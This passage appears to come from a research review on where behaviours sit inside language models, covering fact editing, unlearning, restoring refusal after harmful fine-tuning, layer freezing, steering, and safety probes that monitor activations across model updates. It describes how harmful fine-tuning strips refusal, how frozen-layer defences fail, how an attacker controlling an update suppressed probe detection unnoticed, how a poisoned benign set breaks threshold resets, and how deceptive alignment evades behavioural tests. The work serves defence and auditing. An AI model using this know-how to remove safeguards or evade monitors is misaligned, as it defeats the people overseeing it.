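An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where tracing places a fact, the correlation should have been positive.

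Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from a single layer, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when the prompt was a paraphrase, where the layer explained only 28% of the variation in success and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

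Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks in case replacing a fact was the wrong test. They used ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers.

| Editing task | Most that tracing added to the variation explained by the layer |
|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 0.2 points |
| Restore the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
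| Erase the true answer | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the true answer | 1.1 points |
| Force the true answer although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

The last task is the partial exception. It copies the conditions of causal tracing, including the noise, and has little practical use. The link was clearest with the two forms of fine-tuning, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

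Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some do. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one can override what others contribute. Tracing still helped in choosing which kind of component and which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. The best layer also depends on the measure of success. Edits to later layers generally preserved the model's other knowledge of the subject better but did worse on most other measures. Neither model has more than 6 billion parameters, and the prompts were short English sentences.

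### Edits at random attention heads

Many papers treat a successful edit as evidence of where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the intervention worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random heads, where it often had no noticeable effect.

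That comparison looks like the matched control that many localization claims lack. But the method takes both the heads and the direction from the same activations, so a head where the probe does badly also gets a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, using a preference-training method similar to DPO. The edit has the form

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{edited}}=\mathbf{r}_{\text{original}}+(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o})\sum_{h\in S}W_h\mathbf{b}_h$$

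Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual vector after a layer's attention, $\mathbf{o}$ holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, $S$ is the set of heads under test, and $W_h$ maps a head's output to its contribution to the residual stream. The learned parameters are $\mathbf{a}$, which sets the strength of the edit, and $\mathbf{b}_h$, which sets its direction.

Applying these edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention outputs of the whole model, but applying them to the random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the fully trained model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. So editing a head can work for reasons unrelated to why a researcher chose that head.

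The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the strength of the edit depends on $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o}$, which draws on all 32 heads in the layer, even though only one head writes the edit into the residual stream. The edit may succeed partly because it reads information from the other 31. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" but have no special role in what it writes, though they don't consider this established.

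Location can still matter for other purposes. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), edits to attention improved truthfulness more than edits to MLPs did in both models tested, so the kind of component mattered, even if the particular head may not. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing located heads damages the targeted capability. This is evidence that those heads are necessary, which Wang and Veitch did not test. A model can need a head for a behaviour even when edits in many other places would also change that behaviour.

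### Training only the located parts

The same problem arises in unlearning, training a model to forget particular knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a controlled study in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the located ones. The localization may have been wrong. Researchers seldom know which weights hold a piece of knowledge, and *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. The paper offers a testbed in which researchers plant knowledge in weights they chose in advance.

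Knowing the true location does not settle where to intervene either. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the researchers could accurately identify where they had inserted information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The better choice of weights varied with the training objective and the type of fact. The paper still treats localization as informative, but not sufficient for choosing which weights to change. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four localization methods and concluded that they did not beat untargeted edits, although the evidence was mixed. Deleting located components affected the targeted facts more selectively than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another. But it lowered accuracy on those facts only from 0.90 to 0.66–0.70 before it began to harm related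 facts. The test of another method was inconclusive because its random controls were incomplete.

Training can also make a correct location out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the 800 weight matrices most important for a task in Mistral-7B, froze everything else, and trained the model on that task while trying to preserve its science knowledge. This worked better than training all the weights, but training 800 random matrices with the same split between attention and MLPs worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights, whichever ones they are.

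Chen and colleagues attribute this to changes during training. When they trained all the weights, the set of important connections changed more in attention than in MLPs. Some of that difference may be measurement noise, because circuits found from different samples of the data also agreed less for attention. They argue that localization seems to work in knowledge editing and unlearning because those tasks rely on MLPs, which change less. Their own comparison supports this only weakly. When they made the model forget biology facts, the located matrices gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random ones. For a simple copying skill that relies on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

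A different experiment better supports Chen and colleagues' explanation that the original map failed because it was out of date. They trained the whole model, located the important matrices in the result, then returned to the original model and trained only those matrices. On arithmetic, this clearly improved both the target task and the knowledge they wanted to preserve. The method has limited practical use because finding the matrices requires a complete training run. They also found that the original map could beat random selection if it included more matrices.

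### The depth from which refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues asked the same question about refusal. They fine-tuned six assistants from four families on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the transition depth, the shallowest layer at which patching in the original model's state restores refusal. With the largest amount of harmful data they tried, the average relative transition depth was 0.47 in Tulu 3, a Llama derivative, 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 in Yi-1.5-9B. Across repeated training runs on the same model, the transition depth mostly varied by no more than a few layers.

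The patch's effect depends on which prompt the copied state comes from. In Llama, copying the intact model's state from a benign prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of harmful prompts. Copying it from a different harmful prompt restored roughly half of the possible refusal in the middle layers and nearly all of it at layer 27. By that depth, the state seems to hold a general tendency to refuse that is no longer tied to the request.

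The transition depth is specific to each damaged model. In all six assistants, it was deeper with the largest amount of harmful data than with the smallest amount that removed refusal. It also doesn't mark where refusal is produced. In four intact models, Lee and colleagues located the last layers that write the refusal direction into the residual stream. These layers were above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two.

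Restoring one direction at the located layer may be enough in one model, while another may need the full state. When the researchers reduced the patch to its single most important direction, it kept 89–100% of its effect in OLMo-2-13B but only 0–39% in Llama and 21% in Yi.

### Freezing the layers up to that depth

Freezing all the layers up to layer 15 did not protect refusal from harmful fine-tuning, even if an intact state at that layer is enough to bring refusal back. Lee and colleagues froze those layers in fresh copies of the six models and repeated the fine-tuning. In all six, refusal fell from at least 91% to 3% or less.

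Freezing many layers also limits how much training can change the model, which could weaken any fine-tuning regardless of which layers refusal depends on. The matched control therefore freezes the same number of layers, counted from the other end of the network. If the located layers are special, freezing them should protect the model better than the control does, but it did not protect refusal any better. The table gives the transition depths and the share of answers that a safety classifier rated unsafe, as ranges over three training runs.

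| Model | Located layers frozen | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, located layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 15 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 15–18 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
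| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 19 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 36–40 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The transition moved upwards in most runs, partly because it had to appear above the frozen layers. Those layers are identical in the intact and damaged models, so patching them changes nothing. In Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, the transition appeared only two layers above the frozen layers.

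Llama is more informative because the transition moved about ten layers beyond the frozen part. Freezing layers does not necessarily move the transition, since it stayed at layer 15 in all three runs when Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal. Patching from the damaged model into the intact one gave the same location. At layer 28, a state from the damaged model ended refusal, while a state from a harmlessly fine-tuned copy left it at 78–85%.

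The patching and freezing results are compatible. Patching shows that an intact state at layer 15 is enough to rescue one finished model. Freezing the layers changes the training and so produces a different damaged model, with its own transition depth.

The control is also weak when the frozen region is large, because it freezes the same number of layers from the other end of the model and the two regions overlap. In Yi, the regions have 40 layers each and share 32, so the comparison can hardly separate the effect of which layers are frozen from the effect of how many. In Llama, they have 18 layers each and share only four.

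Lee and colleagues also tested the narrower bands published in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, using the four models that paper reports bands for. After harmful fine-tuning with the published band frozen, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful prompts, compared with at least 93% before fine-tuning. The researchers could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models. The original paper had tested its bands with backdoored or ordinary instruction data, and freezing them largely preserved refusal, so the two results apply to different kinds of fine-tuning.

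### Where freezing helped

Freezing the located layers did protect Llama when a small share of the training data was harmful, as might happen by accident. With 5% harmful data and layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful prompts, compared with 0–10% with nothing frozen and 2–6% under the matched control. It gave unsafe answers 8–16% of the time, compared with 78–94% with nothing frozen, and still learned the intended task. At 15% harmful data, refusal dropped to 8–14%. The training sets were small, and the number of harmful examples may matter as much as their share, so 5% can't be assumed safe for larger sets.

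With small amounts of purely harmful data, the choice of which layers to freeze mattered in other models too. OLMo-2-7B refused 95–98% of harmful prompts with its located layers frozen and 30–50% with the control layers frozen. For Tulu, the figures were 21–52% and 1–5%. The two ranges overlapped slightly in Qwen (33–60% and 26–35%) and Yi (85–93% and 80–87%), which is unsurprising because the two frozen regions share many layers.

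The table shows that freezing the located layers usually made the answers less harmful, even where refusal vanished, while in most models the control had little or no such effect. Counting only refusals would miss this benefit, because the share of answers that were safe without being refusals rose from 7% to 30% across the six models. These answers were fluent, and about two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and then called it illegal.

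With only one layer left to train, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66–73% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96%, while the other four models refused at most 13%. Freezing this much leaves a customer little room to adapt the model. Because the results differ between model families, a developer also cannot assume that the level of protection measured in one family will hold in another.

These experiments all used the same harmful dataset and training objective, and only Llama was tested with the full series of frozen regions. They show that intervening at a measured location can fail as a defence, but not how often it will.

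### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence that relies on a location. Some of the checks come from their tests of repairs that alter a model's weights after harmful fine-tuning.

1. Test against someone who knows the defence. Both layer freezing and a weight repair that had worked on four models failed this test.
2. Report the range in which the defence works. The Llama result would mislead if a paper gave only the figure for 5% harmful data, or only the figure for large amounts.
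3. Measure harmless prompts too. One repair restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98% in Qwen, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones, none of which the original had refused.
4. Beat a matched control. In some tests, one repair did no better than shrinking the fine-tuning changes by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a way to see that the defence has failed. A detector based on the weight changes caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

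Most of the evidence behind the checks comes from Llama-3.1-8B, and no one has shown that a defence that passes all five checks will hold. The checks are still useful for assessing earlier claims. For instance, a paper that reports high refusal after ordinary fine-tuning with a band of layers frozen has not met the first check.

### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering depends less on a location carrying over between models, because a practitioner can search for a suitable layer in the model at hand. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, steered personality, sentiment and style at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B (relative depth 0.48), layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.50) and layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.38). The search matters because steering at a poorly chosen layer can hurt performance. In *TopoSteer* (2026), steering a Llama 8B model at layer 15 improved its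 performance, steering in early layers had almost no effect, and steering at some other layers was worse than not steering at all.

The best layer for intervening varies with the behaviour as well as the model. For refusal, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found it at layer 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama and 8 in a Mistral. For toxicity, it was layer 10 in the Qwen, 20 in the Llama and 21 in the Mistral. Even the best layer can be a poor place to intervene, since steering refusal at layer 20 of the Qwen model still pushed the wrong way in 71% of cases.

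The best layer for steering varies even between prompts. In *Where to Steer* (2026), it was on average 3.8 layers away from the usual fixed choice in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing the best layer for each input improved steering by 55% on average, but this is an upper limit because it assumes the practitioner already knows which layer will work.

A measurement that takes little compute can shorten the search for a layer to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by $d'$, the separation between two sets of activations relative to their spread. When the researchers averaged activations over the tokens of each response, the top-ranked layers were at or near the best layer for steering most behaviours. When they used only the last token, the ranking often failed. In Qwen, it favoured layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours that were easiest to steer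 at layers 14 to 18. The layer where a behaviour is easiest to read can therefore be a poor place to steer it, so a practitioner still has to test steering at the candidate layers.

### Which interventions need a stable location

| Intervention | What it needs from the location |
|---|---|
| Steering, or removing a direction | A fresh search on each model and for each behaviour |
| Editing a fact | A layer that works for most facts in that model, found by testing edits |
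| Training only the located parts | Parts that still matter after the training, and that beat an equal number of random ones |
| Freezing layers against accidental harmful data | Layers that protect better than a matched control, tested over a range of contamination |
| Freezing layers against deliberate harmful training | No other layers through which training could remove refusal |

The first two interventions act on a model that already exists. If the behaviour's location has moved since an earlier version, a new search will find a usable layer, and it does not matter much whether the model normally produces the behaviour there. Starting the search from the layers found in another model can save time.

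Whether freezing layers preserves refusal depends on how the model responds to later training. Even an accurate new search on the current model can't show this, because refusal may come to depend on other layers during that training. A developer who wants to rely on frozen layers has to run the kind of training the layers are meant to withstand, then measure refusal against a matched control, on each model family they plan to protect.

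## What an audit can carry over from one model version to the next

Each time a developer releases a new version of a model, it has to decide which of its old measurements still count. An auditor can use a behaviour's location in three ways, and each requires something different of it:

- As evidence that a safeguard exists. The location must then show that the new version will actually refuse.
- As the place to attach a monitoring probe, which scores activations while the model is in use and flags harmful requests. Harm must still be readable at that layer, and a given score must still mean the same thing.
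- As a shortlist of what to re-check after an update. A poor shortlist wastes time, but it gives no false assurance if the audit also looks elsewhere.

### Ranking prompts and flagging them

A monitoring probe flags a prompt if the prompt's score reaches a fixed threshold. Researchers usually judge the scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

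Suppose harmful prompts have an average score of 2 and benign ones 0, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold $T$ is 1. With equal numbers of each kind,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_h-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\Phi(\mu_h-T)+\Phi(T-\mu_b)}{2}$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the two averages and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An update that moves every score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact and ruins the threshold:

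| Scores | Averages (harmful, benign) | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2, 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| All lower by 2 | 0, −2 | 0.92 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% |
| All higher by 2 | 4, 2 | 0.92 | 99.9% | 84% | 58% |

After the downward shift, a threshold of −1 would restore the original accuracy. An operator with only benign prompts could instead set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. That threshold would be about −0.36 and would catch 64% of harmful prompts.

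### A frozen probe after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues observed this failure in the six assistants they had fine-tuned until refusal almost vanished. They trained probes on the original models at four depths, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from one collection, and applied them unchanged to three fine-tuned copies of each model. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across these 72 cases, but accuracy at the original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further.

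The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because the probes were tested on their training prompts. When probes on Llama-3.1-8B were tested on separate prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words.

Resetting the threshold with benign prompts helped in some tests and hurt in others. In the original Llama test, it raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in four. On the separate prompts, it raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts from 60% to 71%. But in a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, it lowered that average at all four depths, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. An operator should therefore measure the error before resetting the threshold.

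These probes could still rank prompts by harm in models that no longer refused, so a probe that works doesn't show that the safeguard does. As a further control, Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models, which had no safety training, and on the assistants built from them. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the assistants, so most of what the probes detect comes from pretraining. Base models do refuse some harmful requests, but much less often than assistants, and the small difference in AUROC can't explain the large difference in refusal.

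An auditor needs to measure the new version's refusal rate and run a causal test on that version, with a matched control, before using a behaviour's location in particular layers as evidence of a safeguard. The old probe's score can't replace the refusal rate or the causal test.

### Probes under ordinary updates

Harmful fine-tuning is an extreme case, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested routine updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B assistants, using frozen probes for four tasks at six layers. Some updates used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

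| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | none |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning degraded probes at most of the layers tested, though the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of task and layer. In the cases Duan checked, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information mostly survived. Probes for personal information suffered a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those labelled "refusal-compliance". The latter separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest and do not predict whether the model will refuse, so their low failure rate is weak evidence that probes for refusal itself would survive fine-tuning.

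AUROC also misses the kind of shift shown in the toy example. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then tracked the frozen probes at that threshold through 16 public model updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in 18 comparisons, so all 18 would have passed Duan's AUROC criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the base version of Mistral-7B was turned into an assistant. Updating that assistant from version 0.1 to 0.2 instead cut detection of harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%.

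Most of the large changes occurred when a base model became an assistant. Of the eight updates that started from an already post-trained model, only two crossed the limits. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differ in prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) likewise applied base-model probes unchanged to assistants and distilled models. According to Shire and Kim, the probes remained usable as measured by AUROC, but on the distilled models they flagged more benign prompts that sound harmful. The angle between the two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe would still work.

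### What developers report

Developers now describe using probes in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If the first probe's scores drifted upwards, it would send more exchanges to the second stage, which takes more compute. Downward drift would let harmful exchanges skip that stage.

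*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose the threshold on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recurrent probe built at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages.

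All three teams trained their probes on activations from the model they wanted to protect. It is unclear whether the companies refit a probe for every release. Shire and Kim assume that the probe stays unchanged when the model is updated, and make no claim about any deployed system.

Refitting need not mean labelling everything again, because a developer could run the same labelled text through the next model. Alfano and colleagues obtained Beam's activations by running recorded conversations through it, including some that other models had produced. Rerunning the text can still take a lot of computation, since their training set has over a million labelled passages. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts raised training costs 22-fold, and designed probes that could handle such prompts after training only on short ones.

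### What audit laws ask for

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin in 2028 at the earliest and cover compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, meaning company procedures rather than activity inside the model. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, explains that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the developer's duties under the Act, which include publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents.

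A developer could meet duties of this kind without locating any behaviour in particular layers of its model. Evidence about layers would probably matter only if the developer's framework relied on it, for example by listing a probe as a safeguard. The auditor could then ask how the developer had tested the probe on the current version.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model itself. Mahale quotes its documentation rules for high-risk systems, which require "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to interpret its outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions can also request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of this wording specifies layers or activations.

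For developers who do file such evidence, Mahale proposes a test. The developer lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and converts each result into a statement by a fixed rule. The statement is fit to file if

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that lead to the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement the regulator tolerates. In GPT-2 Small, $\pi^*$ was 0.41, far below the 0.80 needed at the most lenient tolerance Mahale considered. The test would be expensive on a large model, since it requires every analysis on the list.

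### A procedure for re-testing

The prompts, their labels and the acceptable error rates carry over between versions, even when directions and thresholds do not. A developer can use them to run the following checks, starting with those that matter for any update.

1. **Measure behaviour.** Run the new version on the same harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts, and score the answers in the same way. Even quantization requires this step, because 4-bit copies can refuse more or less often than the original while their refusal direction barely moves. The cost is generating and scoring the answers.

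2. **Count false alarms at the old threshold.** This takes one pass through the new model for each stored benign prompt and no new labels. In tests across many layers, counting caught 94% of the cases where Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so 20 false alarms would be a warning and 13 would not.

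3. **Count detections, separately for each kind of harm.** Benign prompts can't reveal every failure. When Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update, the attacker reduced detection of one of three targeted categories in three of five runs, without triggering the AUROC rule or a check based on benign scores. A set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed each of these failures. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker has yet tried to evade it. The cost is mainly in labelling the prompts and keeping them secret.

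4. **Repair the probe, trying the cheapest method first.** Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. But replacing just ten of those prompts with high-scoring harmful ones left the probe flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, so the stored set needs protection. If AUROC has fallen, the developer can run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fit a map from the new activations to the old. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's test, which required recovering half of the lost AUROC or exceeding 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-alarm rate off target, so the threshold needs checking again afterwards. Retraining on labelled text is the most expensive option.

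5. **Repeat the localization if a safeguard depends on it.** This calls for matched controls and repeated samples. Lee and colleagues' patching sweeps used eight layers and 40 prompts, or 320 patched answers per damaged model before controls, with two models running side by side. A safeguard made of frozen layers also needs the training test described earlier.

The type of change determines how far down this list to go:

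| Change | What the developer can reuse at first | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Layer, direction and probe | Behaviour and false alarms, with a spot check of detection |
| Fine-tuning | Layer and probe, provisionally | Behaviour, false alarms, detection and AUROC; then repair the probe if needed |
| New release from the same base model | Layer and probe, provisionally | The same, plus any change in prompt format |
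| New pretraining run of the same design | Layer as a starting point | Behaviour, then a new direction and probe |
| New size or family | Relative depth as a rough starting point | Behaviour, then a new search and probe |

Auditors should not reuse a probe unchanged on a model from a separate pretraining run, because the two models can represent the same information in different coordinates. If the new model's vectors have a different number of dimensions, the old probe can't be applied at all.

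An auditor can use a shortlist to order these checks but should not limit the checks to it. Duan trained a predictor to rank combinations of task and layer by their risk of failure. When 30% of the combinations could be re-tested, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler rankings did. But on a model it had not seen, it barely improved on a lookup table. Locations found earlier can also be misleading. For example, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved Llama's transition depth from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

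### Whether behavioural tests are enough

One could argue that an audit needs only the first step. The direct way to test whether a model refuses is to send it harmful requests. The same requests work on any version or family, with no need to find a layer or fit a probe. The evidence above supports much of this argument, because harm remained readable in models that had stopped refusing. Shire and Kim cite a similar result for compressed models, where a probe's preserved AUROC did not show that the model still refused.

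Behavioural tests, however, cover only the situations the auditor tries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other goals. Passing the tests would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Two models with equal refusal rates can also differ in how well refusal survives further training, as did the two OLMo copies that were trained on different text at the end of pretraining.

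This is a good reason to look for internal evidence, but not to trust a particular probe. None of the probe experiments above tested a deceptively aligned model, and the simulated attack shows that an update can suppress a monitored signal. A probe for harmful requests may also fail to detect a model that recognizes harm and conceals its intentions.

Behavioural tests should carry the most weight in deciding whether a new version still refuses. If the refusal rate has fallen, an auditor should conclude that the safeguard has weakened, even if the signal in the old layer is intact. Internal checks are necessary when the developer relies on an internal monitor, because testing the model's answers can't show whether that monitor still works. They are also useful for investigating a change in behaviour or testing whether a safeguard has become easier to remove.
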